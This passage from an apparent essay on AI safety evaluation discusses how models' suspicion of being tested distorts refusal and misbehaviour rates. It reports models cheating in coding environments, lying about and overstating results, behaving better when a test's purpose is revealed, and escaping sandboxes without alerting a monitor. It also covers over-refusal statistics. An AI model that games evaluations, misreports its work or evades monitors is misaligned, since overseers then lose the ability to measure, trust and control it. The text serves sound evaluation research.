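measured rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

If a model suspected a test in 96% of runs, behaved perfectly in those and misbehaved in half of the others, its measured misbehaviour rate would be only 2%. The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 did this, because a model can consider whether it is being tested, dismiss the idea and carry on as usual. A model may also suspect tests during ordinary use, which would make the test more representative than it looks.

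In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the other results for this effect.

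#### Does suspicion change refusals?

Zhuang and Aranguri (*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, 2026) looked for a link between suspicion of being tested and refusal in Qwen3-32B. They chose the 55 harmful requests in the FORTRESS set that most often led the model to mention tests, and sampled 500 answers to each. A language model then sorted the answers by the comments about a test in their written reasoning.

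| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of answers | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of what the model can do | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of what the model will refuse | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both kinds of test | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test with no stated purpose | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Overall, the model refused 44.7% of the time, 10 percentage points more than when it mentioned no test. If suspicion of a test caused the extra refusals, it could have inflated the refusal rate by roughly that much. But a more alarming request may cause both suspicion and refusal. Comparing answers to the same requests partly controls for this. In that comparison, the model complied 32 points more often when it mentioned a test of its abilities than when it mentioned a test of its refusals. Even so, reasoning already heading towards a refusal may be more likely to mention a test of refusals.

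To test for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri replaced a sentence in the model's reasoning with one about a test and let the model continue. The results for their two main sentences differed by 21.9 points, but the paper is inconsistent about which kind of sentence reduced refusals. According to the results section, it was sentences about testing refusals, but according to the discussion, it was sentences about testing abilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the supposed purpose of a test can change the refusal rate, but poor evidence of the direction. Qwen3-32B may also be unusually sensitive to such sentences.

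In a summary of work by the company Goodfire and AISI, bharadwaj reports that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

#### The supposed purpose of the test

Results from agents also suggest that what a model thinks a test measures matters more than whether it suspects it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The agents were working on long tasks when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, though people usually fear the opposite. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed wrong about what a test was for.

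Telling an agent that it was in a test did not significantly change its results, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one shifted them substantially, in opposite directions. For example, an agent might continue despite a warning because it thinks the test measures persistence.

This may explain a result for Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put the model in a programming environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

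The post calls its findings, from a couple of days' work, very tentative, but they show how a low cheating rate can mislead. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of such environments, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on a more ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw. It seemed to lie and overstate its results about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The improvement may have been limited to situations that looked like traps.

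### Scoring the whole answer

One proposal is to measure how dangerous and how useful a model's full answer is, instead of whether the model refused. OpenAI's safe-completion training does this by multiplying a safety grade by a helpfulness grade.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General safety advice without the dangerous steps | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
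| Full instructions | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A refusal count would group the general advice with the full instructions. The product of the safety and helpfulness grades separates them, but it would give an answer graded 0.1 for safety and 1.0 for helpfulness the same 0.1 as the flat refusal, although that answer is far more dangerous. Testers should therefore report the two grades separately, even if developers multiply them for training.

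Scoring an answer well can take subject experts and a realistic task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an example from the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model. Teams worked on scientific scenarios with the model's help, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A yes-or-no label for harmful help would miss both the increase in time saved and the low feasibility. But the exercise measures what the model can contribute, so it gives little evidence of how readily the model helps a malicious user.

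### Changing one thing about a request

Testers can learn more from a pair of requests that differ only in intent. The helpful-only study used pairs of this kind to examine hidden states. In one, a user asks which common houseplants are toxic. In the other, the user adds a wish to slip some into a roommate's food unnoticed. A tester could also send such pairs to a model and count refusals:

intent effect = refusal rate, harmful versions − refusal rate, harmless versions

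A model that refuses 90% of the harmful versions and 5% of the harmless ones has an intent effect of 85 points. If it refuses 60% of the harmless ones instead, the effect is only 30 points, and much of its refusal rate comes from the subject rather than the intent. The added sentence also changes the vocabulary, so a model that reacts to suspicious phrases could still score well. Including similar phrases in some harmless versions would help rule this out. For example, a parent might want to move toxic plants without a toddler noticing.

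A tester can also keep the harmful intent fixed and change the pressure on the model. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) sent three Qwen3.5 models the same harmful requests with and without a fixed ending that urged them to comply. They tested whether a model that is less eager to please would refuse more.

Researchers trained the models on flattering answers, which made them sycophantic. In another version of the training, they added a sycophancy signal to the hidden states while the model learned, then removed it. Because the signal already supplied some of the flattery, training changed the weights less to produce it. In the largest model, this cut the share of sycophantic answers by 53.5 percentage points, or 62.0%, which implies a fall from about 86% to 33%.

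Refusals of the plain requests rose by only 2.1% in relative terms, and in the smallest model they fell. Under pressure, however, ordinary training on flattering answers had substantially weakened refusal, and selected versions with the added signal recovered part of the loss. The largest model recovered about 95%. Choosing the best versions may have exaggerated this result, but a tester who used only the plain requests would have missed the effect and concluded that sycophancy had little to do with safety.

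Wang, Zou and Wu are cautious about inferring from this what the models understood. They didn't measure whether the models recognised the requests as harmful, so they can't tell whether a model that complied had recognised the harm but wanted to please the user. Adding a self-audit to the same requests would be a simple way to find out.

### Tests with nothing to refuse

An open-ended propensity test gives a model an ordinary question or task and records whether it misbehaves without being asked to. Some of these tests use free-form questions to detect emergent misalignment. Others give an agent a job and an opportunity to cheat, deceive its user or exceed its permissions.

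Refusals also complicate these tests. AISI asked models to try to escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach and do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused in 64% of its runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

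If the 64% also applies to the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. An earlier model that never refused could have had nearly the same overall rate if just under 15% of its attempts succeeded. The two models would pose different risks, because the earlier one would attempt the escape whenever someone asked, while an attacker who got around Mythos 5.2's refusals would have a much more capable agent. Reporting refusals and success rates separately shows this difference.

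AISI instructed the models to escape, so the test measures whether they are willing and able to escape on instruction. Measuring a spontaneous tendency to escape would require a task that never mentions escaping. Such tests are harder to design, because the behaviour may be rare and an opportunity that looks too convenient can reveal the test's purpose to the model.

### What system cards report beside refusal

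Developers already publish some of this evidence. According to Mowshowitz's review, the Mythos 5.2 system card has one chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, and separate chapters on agent safety and on alignment, meaning whether the model itself behaves as its developer intends. The alignment chapter covers cheating during training, impossible tasks, behaviour during pilot use, sandbox escapes, honesty, and bias in the model's own favour. It also covers AISI's testing and attempts to read the model's internals.

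The card covers two products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz explains that they are the same underlying model and that Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A tester who sent weapons questions to both could therefore get two different refusal rates from the same weights. The difference would reflect the safeguards around the model rather than its disposition.

OpenAI and Google also report on more than refusals. OpenAI is starting to track the gap between safety tests and real use that Hsu and Arnesen measured. It also reported a marked drop in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, and Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网. These findings affect how far readers can trust the other results, because a tester who can't follow a model's reasoning is less likely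 to notice why it behaved well.

Even a broad system card can have measurements that are hard to combine, because each test has its own scenarios, judge and version of the model. If the refusal rate, harm ratings and agent tests are based on different requests, a reader can't tell whether the model recognised harmful intent in the particular requests it went on to help with.

### A sample report

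A more useful report would include several measurements on the same harmful requests, along with tests on harmless requests and agent tasks. The table shows an example for three invented models with equal refusal rates. "Harm in answers" is the average StrongREJECT score, from 0 to 1, of the answers that aren't refusals.

| Measurement | Model E | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, harmful requests | 80% | 80% | 80% |
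| Task recovery | 98% | 70% | 98% |
| Harm recognition, among recovered tasks | 97% | 70% | 97% |
| Refusal when the model recognises the harm | 83% | 92% | 83% |
| Refusal when it doesn't | 22% | 68% | 22% |
| Harm in answers | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Over-refusal, harmless requests | 3% | 35% | 3% |
| Misbehaviour in ordinary agent tasks | 1% | 1% | 20% |

A comprehension question could supply the second row, and a self-audit that includes harmless requests could supply the third. Matching each rating to the model's answer to the same request gives the next two rows.

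Model E understands the harm in about 95% of the requests but still helps with some of them, and its help is often usable. It needs training to act on that understanding, since teaching it more about what counts as harmful would do little. The developer should also check for recent fine-tuning that weakened refusal.

Model F understands the harm in only 49% of the requests. It also refuses most of the others, and its high over-refusal rate suggests that it is reacting to alarming words. Its answers do little harm now because many of them misinterpret the request. Improving task recovery alone could make the model more dangerous. If task recovery rose to 98% while harm recognition stayed at 70% of recovered tasks, the model would understand the task in 29% of the requests without recognizing the harm. The developer should improve task recovery and harm recognition together, then add harmless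 requests with alarming words to reduce over-refusal.

Model G matches Model E on every measure of recognition and refusal, but when it doesn't refuse, it gives safe, general advice. On harmful requests alone, it looks like the best of the three models, but it misbehaves in a fifth of ordinary agent tasks. More refusal examples probably wouldn't fix that, because those tasks contain no harmful request to refuse. The developer should look for training data that rewarded cheating or taught a narrow bad habit, and compare the model before and after that training.

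The numbers would need error margins. With 300 requests, a refusal rate of 80% is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way, and the harm score is based on only 60 answers. The report should also include how often each model suspected a test. Model E's 1% in agent tasks would be much less reassuring if it suspected a test in nearly every run than if it rarely did.

### The case for simple rates

The argument for refusal rates is persuasive when the test closely resembles the model's actual use. Models harm people through what they write and do, so a defender can argue that a model that declines every dangerous request has protected its users and their possible victims, whatever its hidden states contain. Someone deciding whether to allow a chatbot in a school may reasonably care more about its answers than about the reasons for them. The argument is weaker when people use the model in new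 ways, because the tester then needs some reason to expect the same behaviour.

Simple refusal rates are also cheaper to measure. A refusal test might need one answer to each of 300 requests, while sampling five answers to each of three wordings per request would take 4,500. Souly and colleagues paid about $1.84 per answer for human labels, so labelling every answer by hand would cost roughly $8,300 instead of $550, and agent tasks would add to that. A large developer can easily afford this, but an academic group comparing dozens of models may not be able to. Refusal rates are also easier to compare across studies than a long table of results, provided the studies use the same requests, judge and number of attempts.

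The most serious objection is that developers can train a model to do well on any new measure. HARC, for example, directly raises the harm signal on harmful requests. If a tester then used the same signal to measure recognition, a high reading would partly reflect that training. A developer could also train a model to rate requests correctly in a self-audit without changing how it answers them.

Refusal rates have the same weakness, and developers have been training on refusals for longer. The best protection is to keep some measurements out of training. In the helpful-only study, the judge that rewarded the models that had constitutional training didn't see their reasoning, so that reasoning should be somewhat more trustworthy evidence than if the judge had graded it. Using several different kinds of measurement also helps, because training that improves one through a shortcut is less likely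 to improve the others.

A refusal rate works well as a quick check between two versions of the same model. If it drops sharply on the same requests with the same judge, the developer knows something has changed and can use the slower tests to find out what. A stable rate is less informative, since fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on ordinary tasks without changing its refusals much.
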